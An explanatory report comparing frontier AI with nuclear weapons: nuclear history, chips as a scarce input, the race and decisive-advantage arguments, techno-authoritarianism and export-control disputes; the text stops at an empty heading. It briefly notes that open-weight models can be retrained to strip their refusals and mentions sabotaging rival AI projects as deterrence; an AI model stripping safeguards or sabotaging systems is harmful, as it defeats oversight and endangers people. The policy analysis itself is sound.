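# AI and Nuclear Weapons Compared: Strategic Advantage and Techno-Authoritarianism

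## What does it mean to compare AI with nuclear weapons?

Politicians, military strategists, scientists and the heads of technology companies often compare artificial intelligence (AI) with nuclear weapons. Some mean that AI could kill on a similar scale. Others mean that it will determine which states hold power, as many people in 1945 expected of the atomic bomb. Writers have compared AI with at least fifty other things, including electricity and contact with extraterrestrials, but the nuclear comparison appears to have become the most prominent, according to the nuclear-policy scholar Rebecca Gibbons (2026) in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. It is now used throughout government rhetoric, policy debate and the press.

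People who compare AI with nuclear weapons are usually making an argument about power. They argue that AI matters to states as much as the bomb did, that a state that leads in AI can make its lead last, and that such a lead could entrench rule by surveillance and automated force without democratic checks. Judging this argument requires some nuclear history and a rough idea of what goes into an AI system.

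### The bomb and its politics

An atomic bomb works by fission. A neutron splits the nucleus of a heavy atom, releasing energy and more neutrons, which split other nuclei. In a large enough mass of the right material, this chain reaction grows out of control in about a millionth of a second. Getting the right material is the hard part. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is the isotope that can sustain the explosion, so a bomb-maker has to enrich the uranium, or make plutonium in a reactor and extract it from the spent fuel. Both routes require large, expensive plants.

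The Manhattan Project, a wartime American programme with British and Canadian help, was the first to do this. The US Army ran it from 1942 at a cost of about two billion dollars. Plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee enriched uranium, reactors at Hanford in Washington State made plutonium, and a laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico, under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, designed the weapons. The project's scientists exploded the first device in the New Mexico desert in July 1945. In August, American aircraft dropped one bomb on Hiroshima and another on Nagasaki.

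For the next four years no other state had the bomb. The monopoly ended in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb it had built with help from spies inside the Manhattan Project. The monopoly had not stopped the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948, and anyone who expects a short lead in AI to settle world politics has to account for that.

Once both sides had bombs, the main question was whose would survive an attack. A state has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Submarines hidden at sea are the most dependable way to maintain this capability. When both sides have it, each can destroy the other even after being struck first, a condition strategists call mutual assured destruction, or MAD. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) dates MAD's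 restraining effect on the great powers to the late 1950s, but notes that military planners have long considered a "counterforce" attack, a first strike to cripple the enemy's nuclear forces. MAD therefore lasts only as long as states keep their forces able to survive such an attack. Kimball's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) points out that the United States, China and Russia are all upgrading their arsenals to close gaps they perceive in their deterrents.

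Efforts to put the bomb under international control began before anyone had tested it. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr appealed to Churchill and Roosevelt during the war. In 1946 an American government committee produced the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, and the financier Bernard Baruch took a revised version to the United Nations. Under the Baruch Plan, an international body would have controlled the raw materials and run every dangerous nuclear activity. The United States would have given up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union refused. The political scientist Sophia Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, collects explanations from historians and analysts: rising Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy, American domestic politics, and a Soviet perception that the plan would cement American dominance.

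The agreement that succeeded, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, came two decades later and required less. It opened for signature in 1968, took effect in 1970, and let the five states that had already tested a bomb keep their weapons. The other members promised never to acquire any and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea left; all four have the bomb. Hatz reports the view of Boudreaux and colleagues that the treaty became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both saw a benefit in keeping other countries from getting the bomb, which would mean that the arms race had to come first.

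### What goes into frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time. Each model is a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers start with random weights and feed the model enormous quantities of text, code and images. After each batch, a program adjusts the weights slightly to improve the model's predictions. In later stages, developers reward the model for completing tasks, such as fixing software.

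Training an AI model takes data, compute, algorithms and skilled people. Compute is computing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips. The algorithms determine how much ability a given amount of compute produces, and skilled people devise them and keep the training from going wrong. Training produces a file of weights. Anyone who has this file and enough chips can run the model, whether they trained it, bought it or stole it, and developers of open-weight models publish the file.

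Compute matters both for training a model and for running it. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, emphasizes the second use in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He expects that the hardware used for one future model could run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. A state with more chips would then have more AI workers as well as a better model.

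Chips are also the ingredient that governments can most easily count and block, because they are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain, while data, algorithms and weights are information that people can copy. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) reports that the United States and China together control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. For these reasons, people who look for AI's counterpart to enriched uranium nearly always settle on chips. The counterpart to the finished bomb is harder to find, because a thief who steals a file of weights, unlike one who steals a bomb, can run as many copies as the available chips allow.

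### Five claims under one comparison

"AI is like nuclear weapons" can mean at least five different things.

The comparison can mean that AI is as destructive as nuclear weapons. The entrepreneur Elon Musk went further, calling AI a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons, as Klyman and Piliero record. *Today's AI Threat*, published by Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), objects to this version of the comparison because the sudden effects of a nuclear attack are a misleadingly simple model for the harm AI might do.

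Comparing AI with nuclear weapons can mean that AI is as decisive for power as nuclear weapons, so that states with it will dominate states without it. A technology's effect on national power is separate from its capacity to kill. Electricity and steam power changed the ranking of nations, though neither is a weapon. An engineered plague could kill millions but would be of little use to a government that wanted to rule the survivors.

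The comparison can mean that AI is as likely as nuclear weapons to cause a race, in which each side hurries because it expects the other to. The press often refers to an AI arms race, but the scholars in Hatz's review mostly prefer "technology race" for the field as a whole and keep "arms race" for military applications. AI is a general-purpose technology, used across the whole economy, and much of the competition in it is commercial.

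A fourth meaning is that governments can control AI through a scarce input, advanced chips, as they control nuclear weapons through enriched uranium and plutonium. Klyman and Piliero think the two technologies are more different than alike, but they agree that advanced models can't be built without advanced chips.

The last claim is that AI needs international control as much as nuclear weapons did. People who make this claim tend to have in mind the IAEA or an agency modeled on it.

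None of the five claims follows from any other. If AI is as destructive as the bomb but requires no scarce input, the need for control is as great as it was in 1946, but there is no scarce material to make inspections possible. The claims also lead to opposite policies, so two people who both say AI is like the bomb may disagree about what to do. Someone who thinks AI will decide who holds power, and who sees a rival close behind, has a reason to go faster, while someone who thinks AI could kill everyone has a reason to stop and ask the rival to do the same.

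### Who has drawn the comparison, and why

Early comparisons of AI with nuclear weapons reflected both fear of catastrophe and interest in power. According to Hatz, some of the first studies looked back to the 1940s out of concern about threats to human survival, while others were about strategy. In a 2017 report for Harvard's Belfer Center, Greg Allen and Taniel Chan examined how the US government had managed nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biological technology, in order to work out what it should do about AI. Hatz writes that the goals they drew from this history included preserving American leadership, supporting peaceful use and reducing the risk of catastrophe.

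In September of the same year, Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that "whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." Speeches about the AI race have often quoted the line since, generally without what came next. Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, reported that Putin went on to call a monopoly "strongly undesirable" and promised that Russia would share its AI know-how as it shares its nuclear technology. Readers need not take the promise at face value, but the nuclear comparison in that speech was about exporting know-how rather than about weapons.

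The fear of destruction became more prominent in 2023, when hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement, quoted by Klyman and Piliero, that the world should treat extinction from AI as a danger on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement ranks dangers but makes no claim about which state will prevail, and a signatory could consistently believe that none would. Calls for international control increased at about the same time. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, proposed an equivalent of the IAEA for AI. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* lists Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among those who have pointed to the same agency as a model.

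The word "race" then returned in official documents. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was published that November with the unanimous approval of the commission's 12 members. Its first key recommendation was that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence, or AGI, before anyone else. The commission's definition of AGI is odd because it begins with systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" and ends with systems that surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The second part is close to what most people in the field call superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and is a much larger promise to make to a legislature. The proposed means were more ordinary: multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre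 companies, and a "DX" rating, which would rank the project's supplies highest in the Pentagon's priority system.

Three months later the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, visited Oak Ridge, where the Manhattan Project had enriched its uranium. Wright called for a "Manhattan Project 2", with OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman in attendance, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit*. WPLN's *We’re at the start of Manhattan Project 2*, a local radio report, says Wright thought an American victory was as critical in this race as it had been in "Manhattan Project 1". The White House has since linked its Genesis Mission, a government AI programme, to the Manhattan Project as well. The historian Adam Tooze objected to the comparison in Caixin's *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* (2026), a column titled, in English, "No, the AI race is not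 a present-day Manhattan Project". Tooze wrote that officials invoke Los Alamos to create urgency and drama but also some reassurance, and that the resulting picture is too tidy to reflect the danger people are actually in.

### What scholars have made of it

Politicians use the comparison to win support, while researchers have mostly used it to look for lessons. Hatz's review of 43 scholarly works is the best overview of their findings. Hatz searched two bibliographic databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, then followed up the references in the works found. Each work had to be mainly about AI risk or AI governance and draw explicitly on nuclear history, theory or institutions. Hatz excluded works that mention the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory in any depth, make no recommendations, or only propose extending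 existing treaties to cover AI weapons.

The 43 works fall into four problem areas. One is the early years of a transformative technology, which for nuclear weapons ran roughly from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the collapse of the plans for international control. Katja Grace studied the physicist Leó Szilárd's efforts to persuade colleagues to keep fission research secret and found that their success was limited or ambiguous. Toby Ord studied Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project and concluded that even Los Alamos-level security would leave rival AI teams close behind.

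Another group of comparisons is about security and strategy. Stafford and colleagues built a model that combines an arms race with a patent race. In it, spending on safety can raise total risk by encouraging competitors to deploy immature systems sooner, and the danger is especially high when competitors are closely matched. This group also includes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the proposal that states might deter one another by threatening to sabotage AI projects.

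Verification is a recurring problem in work on international institutions and agreements, because inspectors can find a reactor far more easily than a program. Mauricio Baker argues that focusing on chips could reduce the difficulty to a level nuclear inspectors have managed before. The remaining group concerns domestic safety regulation and draws on the rules for nuclear power stations, such as the principle that an operator must show in advance that risks stay below a set threshold.

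Hatz's main finding is that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies are not much alike. It provides a vocabulary for strategic problems, as well as warnings. Even a nuclear policy that would plainly fail for AI is a lesson. The comparison also makes drastic proposals for AI easier to discuss, because serious people once made a similarly drastic proposal that states give up the bomb to an international body.

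This finding is persuasive within limits, but the search method favors it. A search for works that draw lessons from nuclear history will find writers who thought there were lessons to draw and miss most of those who thought the exercise pointless. The finding can also support only limited conclusions. A warning from 1946 may be valuable even if chips have little in common with uranium, but an argument that AI will give states power because the bomb did depends on the two being alike in exactly that respect.

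### Techno-authoritarianism

Little of this literature is about what a government might do to its own people. Gibbons comes near the subject by comparing two kinds of sole authority. An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that could eventually contribute to harm on a huge scale. In both cases, members of the public and national leaders have worried about leaving such decisions to one person.

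Techno-authoritarianism, the larger worry about concentrated power, is rulers' use of digital technology to watch, influence and coerce people without effective legal or democratic limits. "Digital authoritarianism" usually means the same thing. Common methods include face recognition, interception of messages, internet censorship and organised disinformation. China is the standard example. It filters the internet, runs dense camera networks and uses advanced technology to repress the Uyghurs in Xinjiang.

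Some institutions use "techno-authoritarianism" only for authoritarian governments, while others also apply it to elected governments that use the same tools. The definition above depends on whether effective limits exist, so secret mass surveillance in a democracy can qualify, while a wiretap that a court has approved and can stop does not. Some American writers also use the word for the political outlook of technology executives who would prefer not to be constrained by voters, but this report uses it only for what rulers do.

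The term "techno-authoritarianism" also covers methods that differ widely in how much they rely on AI. A government can shut down the internet before an election with only compliant telephone companies and no AI, but it would need a great deal of AI to read every message its citizens send and pick out the disloyal. We can therefore learn very little from shutdowns about whether AI will make dictatorships last longer.

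### The argument in three premises

Set out so that each part can be tested, the argument that joins the bomb to techno-authoritarianism looks like this:

1. Frontier AI will matter to the power of states at least as much as nuclear weapons did.
2. A state that takes a clear lead in AI can keep that lead or widen it.
3. Whoever holds such a lead can use it to entrench rule by surveillance and automated force, without democratic checks.

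Amodei's essay is the fullest statement of the argument. For the first premise, he asks the reader to imagine 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere around 2027 and working ten times as fast as everyone else. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". If one country's military owned it, Amodei cannot see how countries without an equivalent could defend themselves, and he compares the contest to a war between humans and mice. Strategists call a lead of that size a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that one actor could dominate all others if it chose to.

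Nuclear weapons have let weaker states deter stronger ones. Amodei suspects that powerful AI could defeat the nuclear deterrent, for example by finding submarines, though he grants that this may not be feasible. This suspicion goes well beyond the claim that AI is as important as the bomb. He makes the nuclear comparison most bluntly when discussing trade, where he likens selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

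The second premise depends on recursive improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces the next, stronger AI systems. Amodei wrote that AI was already producing much of Anthropic's code, and that it might be only one or two years before one generation could build the next on its own. Whoever reached that point first could pull further ahead with each generation. Amodei uses the same idea to answer people who expect defences to keep pace with attacks. Amodei accepts that drones can fight drones, but only if the defender's AI is about as good as the attacker's, which a runaway lead would rule out.

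For the third premise, Amodei argues that existing dictatorships are constrained because they need people to carry out their orders, and people often have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be. Automated weapons and surveillance would have no such limits, and a handful of people could operate them. Combined with dominance over other countries, this would lead to what Amodei calls "a global totalitarian dictatorship".

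Amodei says that nothing in the essay is meant to convey certainty or even likelihood. Anthropic supplies AI to American defence and intelligence agencies, which is part of the remedy he recommends. That is a reason to check the premises one at a time, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

These claims do not all depend on each other. If the first two are true, one state would become dominant, but it would not necessarily rule badly. The third could be true even if the second is false. Amodei describes a world of several evenly matched powers, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where none can conquer the others and each represses its own population with AI that the population cannot resist. Rivals who caught up quickly would prevent a world dictatorship but might not help people living under a dictatorship in their own country.

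The third premise applies to democracies and companies as well as dictators. Amodei's list of dangers starts with the Chinese Communist Party, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, then undemocratic countries with large data centres, then AI companies, including Anthropic. His remedy is for a coalition of democracies to get ahead and stay ahead. That would be safe only if courts, legislatures and officials who can refuse an order kept restraining governments that hold these tools. Amodei concedes that governments might get around those restraints because the tools need so few people to run them.

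## Where does the comparison hold and where does it fail?

The first premise is that frontier AI will matter to states as much as the bomb did. The bomb's importance came from more than its destructive power, since American firebombs killed about as many people in Tokyo in one night of March 1945 as the atomic bomb killed in Hiroshima. It also mattered that a state either had the bomb or didn't, that few could make the material it required, and that governments owned every bomb. AI shares only some of these properties, and each difference changes what a government can expect to gain from being ahead in AI.

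| Property | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI | What follows for strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of technology | Weapon | General-purpose technology | Power depends on how widely a country uses AI as well as on who invents it |
| Value | Mostly a threshold | Mostly continuous | A weaker state may have no point at which it has caught up enough |
| Key input | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Chips, plus weights that anyone can copy | Governments can slow a rival's training but can't recall a copied model |
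| Owner | The state | Mostly private companies | A national lead belongs to firms that want to sell it |
| Evidence of capability | A test that others can detect | Benchmarks and guesswork | Rivals plan for the worst case |
| Uses | One that dominates | Many, on the same chips and weights | Limits cost more, and inspectors can't easily tell peaceful use from military use |

### Weapon or general-purpose technology

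In June 2025, the political scientist Michael Horowitz and the analyst Lauren Kahn made the best-known case against using nuclear weapons as a framework for AI, in AI Frontiers. Their first argument is that AI has a wider range of uses than nuclear technology. Nuclear fission has civilian uses, but it supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and its most important use in world politics is the bomb. Armies will put AI into weapons, but Horowitz and Kahn expect commercial work and military tasks such as decision support to be more common uses.

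A bomb gives a state power once the state can deliver it, but a general-purpose technology does so as the state's firms, hospitals, ministries and armed forces learn to use it, and the country that invents it may not gain the most. The English chemist William Perkin made the first commercially successful synthetic dye in 1856, yet by 1900 German companies dominated the world's dye industry. A state with the second-best AI and the best-organised factories could do well in the same way, unless the best AI could also organise the factories.

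Having many uses also makes a technology harder to restrict. Fuel for most nuclear power stations contains 3 to 5 per cent of the fissile isotope of uranium, while weapons designers want about 90 per cent, and inspectors can measure the difference. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) describes the IAEA's core task as detecting in time whether a state has diverted a significant quantity of material from its civilian programme. In AI there may be nothing to divert, because the model that checks a hospital's software for flaws can also look for flaws in an enemy's power grid, using the same weights on the same chips.

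Panda and the political scientist Christopher David LaRoche note a further difference in their 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay on the trouble with the nuclear-AI analogy. In a passage that Gibbons quotes, they write that nuclear history has no analogue to the "public release of a generally usable, improvable, and potentially transformative capability". Someone who downloads an open-weight model, unlike a state that buys a bomb, can retrain it for a new purpose or remove its refusals. Gibbons adds that AI's harm comes after release, when people use models maliciously at scale. A developer's decision to release a model therefore resembles a decision about proliferation more than a decision to launch a weapon.

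### Threshold or continuous value

Horowitz and Kahn argue that only nuclear weapons have binary value. Even the oldest and crudest bomb transforms its owner's position, which is why Israel and the United States attacked the Iranian enrichment sites at Natanz and Fordow in 2025. An old machine gun or aircraft carrier doesn't have that effect, and neither does an old AI model, because AI's usefulness rises with its performance.

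The nuclear threshold that mattered most was second-strike capability, which a state could reach long after its first test. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 but for years had no dependable way of delivering many to American cities. China tested one in 1964 but did not deploy missiles that could reach the whole continental United States until around 1981. Still, a state that reached the threshold could relax somewhat. Britain deters Russia although Russia has roughly twenty times as many warheads. As long as Britain can be sure of destroying Moscow after a Russian attack, further Russian warheads add little to Russia's power over it.

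AI may have no such stopping point. Suppose an electricity company's software contains 100 flaws that an intruder could exploit. The company's AI finds 90, which its engineers fix. A hostile state's stronger AI finds 95, including the same 90, so the attacker has five ways in. A year later, the company's AI finds 97 and the state's finds 99, so the attacker still has two ways in and needs only one. Both sides have improved a great deal, but their relative position still matters.

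But in the same example, being ahead gives no advantage if both systems find all 100 flaws. Many of AI's benefits also don't come from contests. A Danish hospital that diagnoses cancer earlier loses nothing when a German hospital does it earlier still. Continuous value can therefore make a small lead decisive only in contests where neither side is close to the maximum. Cyber operations, weapons design and intelligence analysis might meet those conditions for a long time. Much of the civilian economy wouldn't, although a richer country can afford a larger army.

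Horowitz and Kahn concede that superintelligence could introduce a binary effect by giving its creator a lasting first-mover advantage, though they call the concept ambiguous and unproven. Amodei is worried about this possibility. The article's argument about continuous value describes AI well so far, and it is a good reason not to treat each new model as another Hiroshima. But it can't rule out a later threshold, and someone who expects one within a few years could accept nearly everything else in the article.

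### Scarce material or copyable software

The IAEA assumes that a state might be able to make one bomb from 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or from 8 kilograms of plutonium. These figures change slowly because they depend on physics. Theft also reduces the owner's stock by the amount taken, and the owner can check for this by weighing what remains.

A thief can copy an AI model's weights and leave the original in place, so the owner may never find out. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that AI has no input like plutonium or enriched uranium that a group of states can keep from everyone else. They describe the nonproliferation system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody can get without them.

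Chips are the nearest candidate, and the article fairly describes how close they come. The Taiwanese company TSMC dominates production of the most advanced chips, it depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML, and Nvidia dominates chip design. But Horowitz and Kahn also cite large-scale smuggling into China, the profit Chinese firms can make by learning to replace imported chips, and better algorithms that get more performance from each chip. They add that states will have much less reason to stockpile controlled chips if open-weight models slightly behind the frontier do most commercial and military jobs well enough.

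However, they make nuclear weapons sound easier to control than they were. They contrast software with "finite, geographically concentrated raw materials", but uranium is about as common in the Earth's crust as tin. The bottleneck for a bomb-maker was always the plant needed to produce fissile material. On present evidence, an advanced chip factory is even harder to copy, since North Korea has made its own fissile material but has no advanced chip industry. The better objection is that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI falls as algorithms improve, while the uranium needed for a bomb stays roughly constant. A limit that holds back a dangerous model this year may therefore not hold back an equally dangerous one in three years.

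A government that controls chips can delay a rival in reaching the frontier of AI and reduce how many copies of a model the rival can run. It can do little about a capable model that is already outside its control. How long the delay lasts and whether the controls are worthwhile depend on how well they work in practice.

### State or private ownership

Private industry helped build the atomic bomb. DuPont built and ran the reactors at Hanford for a fee of one dollar. But the US government owned the plants and the product, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made fissile material government property. With frontier AI, private companies own the model weights and most of the data centres, and governments are among their customers.

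The technology analyst Ben Thompson has argued that a government would destroy a private company that developed nuclear weapons, according to a summary of a Dwarkesh Podcast episode. If AI were really like the bomb, then, no government would let private companies develop it as they do now. Washington has not nationalised any AI company, but Web Directions' *The most important question nobody’s asking about AI* reports that it threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, a 1950s law that lets the government compel industry to serve national defence.

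The AI lead attributed to America or China belongs to firms with investors to repay, and Horowitz and Kahn point out that such firms profit by making their models widely available. The commanders of the Manhattan Project did not have to worry that Los Alamos would sell its technology to customers abroad. A government that wanted a monopoly on AI would first have to take it from its own companies, which would affect domestic liberty as well as strategy.

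### A visible test or an uncertain capability

On 3 September 1949, an American weather-reconnaissance plane flying between Japan and Alaska picked up radioactive debris from the first Soviet nuclear test, which the Soviet government had meant to keep secret. President Truman announced the test less than three weeks later.

Unlike a nuclear test, a training run leaves no debris for other states to detect. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but the images don't show how good the model inside it is, and a company can use a model internally for months before the public hears of it. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* compares the New Mexico explosion of July 1945 with the possible arrival of superintelligence. That one explosion proved the bomb worked, but no single demonstration could establish that an AI was superior to humans at nearly all cognitive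 tasks. A state might therefore reach superintelligence without being sure of it, or announce that it had when it hadn't.

Some nuclear tests were also hard to detect. Seismologists in the early 1960s could not reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, and negotiators for a complete test ban disagreed over how many inspections a year would settle doubtful cases. Daley (2026) begins his warnings for AI in *Proving the Negative* with this dispute. In early 1963, Washington wanted seven inspections and Moscow offered three. The treaty they signed that summer did not cover underground tests. Verifying an agreement on AI would be more like detecting underground tests than like the case of the plane over the Pacific.

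Uncertainty also affects strategy. Panda writes that when the stakes are high enough, governments can't put the worst case out of their minds, which is why fear of a Soviet first strike never left American planning. Panda sees a similar fear in AI, that an adversary will cross some key threshold first. Such fears can be mistaken. During the 1960 election campaign, American politicians warned of a "missile gap", claiming that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles when it had only a handful ready to fire. Satellite photographs eventually corrected the mistake, but by then the United States had begun a large build-up. CISAC warns that treating AI like a sudden nuclear attack could bring back the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the arms race's most dangerous moments.

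### The case for keeping AI in dangerous company

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, defends the comparison. It classes AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technology as catastrophic dual-use technologies, which have legitimate uses but could let a small number of people kill a large number. States have found ways to keep nuclear, chemical and biological technology from terrorists by controlling materials, guarding information and building safeguards into legitimate use, though they don't treat the three identically. For AI, the paper proposes controlling chips, securing model weights against theft and training models to refuse dangerous requests.

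This avoids much of what Horowitz and Kahn object to. Biology is a general-purpose science, its knowledge spreads freely and a pathogen copies itself, yet few people think governments should leave smallpox uncontrolled. A technology can differ from uranium and still be one of the few things that states should try to keep from murderers. Horowitz and Kahn reply that AI's help to would-be weapon makers may be hypothetical, and that more physics PhDs would also make such weapons easier to acquire, though nobody regulates degrees like weapons. This reply is weaker now than it was in mid-2025, because models have improved greatly. A doctorate also takes years and produces one physicist, while a released model can at once advise anyone who has the hardware. Gibbons, writing in September 2026, lists biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure among the uses that experts fear.

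But belonging to the catastrophic group is no evidence that a technology decides which states hold power. The Soviet Union ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons. The programme could have killed millions, but it did nothing to prevent the country's decline. To argue that AI would decide which states hold power, *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on a separate prediction that superintelligence would give its owner overwhelming superiority. Its disagreement with Horowitz and Kahn therefore depends on whether the threshold they set aside is real and close.

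Bhaskar Chakravorti (2026) defends the comparison on different grounds. In a March 2026 *Foreign Policy* article, he argued that people should stop reflexively comparing AI to the Industrial Revolution or electrification and consider it alongside nuclear weapons. He argues that both involve systemic risk, a need for coordination, and early years full of brinkmanship, market speculation and inadequate institutions. In the 1950s, for example, Americans bought millions of penny shares in uranium mines, many of which held little uranium. Chakravorti is comparing periods more than devices. His comparison survives most of the differences in the table, since institutions can lag behind software as easily as behind bombs, but it is also less informative, because new railways also came with speculation and poor regulation. A reader would have to believe already that the dangers of AI are as large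 as those of nuclear weapons to prefer the nuclear precedent to the railway one.

### Amodei, Huang and the billion processors

Amodei compared selling chips to arming North Korea, which led to a public quarrel in 2026. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, answered that a billion people own Nvidia processors.

Nvidia and Anthropic both have money at stake in export restrictions. Nvidia designs the chips and loses potential buyers with every restriction. Anthropic competes with Chinese model developers, who would be stronger rivals with better chips, and restrictions also leave more chips for companies like Anthropic to buy. These interests give roughly equal reason to be suspicious of each company, so their arguments have to be judged on their merits.

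Amodei's comparison fails on the details. The nearest nuclear equivalent of a chip is fissile material, and a chip can't destroy anything until someone has put thousands together and trained or obtained a model. North Korea is also a poor stand-in for China. Selling a bomb to a state that has none makes it a nuclear power, whereas China already has a large share of the world's AI computing power, and another shipment adds to it. Yet the policy Amodei wants can be defended without the comparison. If AI's value is continuous and relative position matters in military contests, then every large shipment narrows the gap a little, and a government that wants to keep the gap has a reason to object to each one. That argument supports counting chips and weighing the influence and revenue lost by blocking a sale against the advantage kept. The comparison makes such weighing seem indecent, because nobody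 would do it over selling a warhead to Pyongyang.

Huang is right that a thing in so many homes isn't a bomb, but his reply hardly addresses the policy. Most of the processors in those homes draw graphics for computer games, and nobody can train a frontier model by collecting them. The dispute concerns data-centre chips, which developers link together by the tens of thousands. Grade and concentration matter for chips as they do for radioactive material. Millions of households own a smoke detector containing a speck of radioactive americium, but that doesn't justify selling plutonium.

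Huang and Amodei were also answering different questions. Huang was denying that his product is as destructive as a nuclear weapon, while Amodei's argument for restricting it depends mainly on AI being as decisive as nuclear weapons in determining who holds power.

### Industrialisation as the rival comparison

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks the bomb is the wrong precedent for AI. In CEOInterviews' *Dwarkesh Patel on AGI*, he says nuclear technology is self-contained and has obvious offensive uses, while intelligence is "much more like the industrial revolution", which was a broad process of growth and automation rather than a single machine. Web Directions also compares AI to the industrial revolution, and warns that power-hungry leaders can easily abuse open-ended regulatory terms such as "catastrophic risk".

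On the properties in the table, industrialisation fits AI better than the bomb does. Industrialisation was general in purpose, continuous in value, mostly in private hands and impossible to ban. But it also gave the countries that industrialised early power over those that came late. In the First Opium War, which began in 1839, a small British force with steamships defeated China, the largest empire in Asia. Britain's industrial lead helped it rule about a quarter of the world's people and lasted for most of a century, whereas the American nuclear monopoly lasted four years. If AI is like industrialisation, that strengthens the claim that AI will decide who holds power.

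Nuclear weapons and industrialisation differ most as precedents in how long a country that is behind needs to catch up and how it becomes safe. Japan began to industrialise in earnest after 1868 and defeated Russia in 1905, so a determined latecomer needed about 37 years, and it could buy warships from Britain in the meantime. There was no clear threshold at which Japan became safe. How much time AI would give a latecomer depends on how fast leads grow and how fast rivals close them. Patel's comparison with industrialisation would be least apt if AI research automated itself inside one company's data centres, because a single system would then come close to being the whole revolution.

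### Which of the five claims survive

The claim that AI is as destructive as nuclear weapons is wrong if it means that AI destroys in the same way. A model doesn't explode, and it can do harm only through people, software or laboratories. CISAC thinks AI more closely resembles nuclear winter, the slow failure of harvests after a nuclear war, than the attack itself. The catastrophic dual-use group's weaker claim, that AI could help a few people do harm on a very large scale, still holds and is enough to justify precautions.

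The claim about power holds up, but more because AI resembles industrialization than because it resembles nuclear weapons. AI may change the ranking of nations more than the bomb did, since the bomb ended up protecting weak states as well as strong ones. AI will be decisive in Amodei's sense only if a lead lasts or there really is a threshold ahead.

AI seems at least as likely as nuclear weapons to cause a race. The superpowers could eventually agree to cap their missiles because each had more than enough to destroy the other. AI competitors have not agreed on what level of capability would be enough, can't see clearly how far their rivals have got, and have commercial reasons to hurry even without military pressure.

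The comparison partly holds for control through a scarce input, though perhaps only for a limited time. Controlling chips can constrain who trains frontier models and how many copies run. But it can't limit the spread of dangerous models the way controlling plutonium limits the spread of nuclear weapons, because matching an existing model takes fewer chips every year and its weights can be sent over a network.

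The comparison makes a stronger case that international control of AI is needed than that it is achievable. AI's dangers aren't confined by borders, but its peaceful and military uses look alike, and its capabilities are hard to observe. Panda notes that even with nuclear weapons, the main obstacles to verification were political, both at home and abroad. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, and should come first. Horowitz and Kahn would follow bodies that set standards for widely available technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, rather than the IAEA. That approach would suit AI if standards could be revised after a failure, as they are after a plane crash, but if a lead in AI can become permanent, the first serious failure might leave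 nobody able to revise them.

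## Can a lead in AI become a lasting advantage?

A lead in AI gives a state power only if the state can use it to do something its rivals can neither match nor prevent. There are several ways to do this, and some take much longer than others.

The slowest way to turn a lead in AI into a lasting advantage is through economic output. A country whose firms can run software that does the work of engineers and accountants will produce more, and its government can tax the extra output to pay for warships or foreign aid. But firms have to reorganise first, which takes years. In weapons research, AI can shorten the time between an idea and a blueprint, but someone still has to test the weapon and build it in quantity.

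AI can be put to use quickly in cyber operations because they need no factory. A model that finds unknown flaws in software lets its owner break into an opponent's networks within days, and the owner can use the same model to repair its own. Intelligence agencies could also use AI almost at once, because they already collect far more recordings and images than their analysts can study. Diplomats would benefit indirectly. A government that knows the other side's fallback position bargains better, and one that controls access to the best models can offer it to friends and withhold it from others.

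### Ordinary leads and decisive ones

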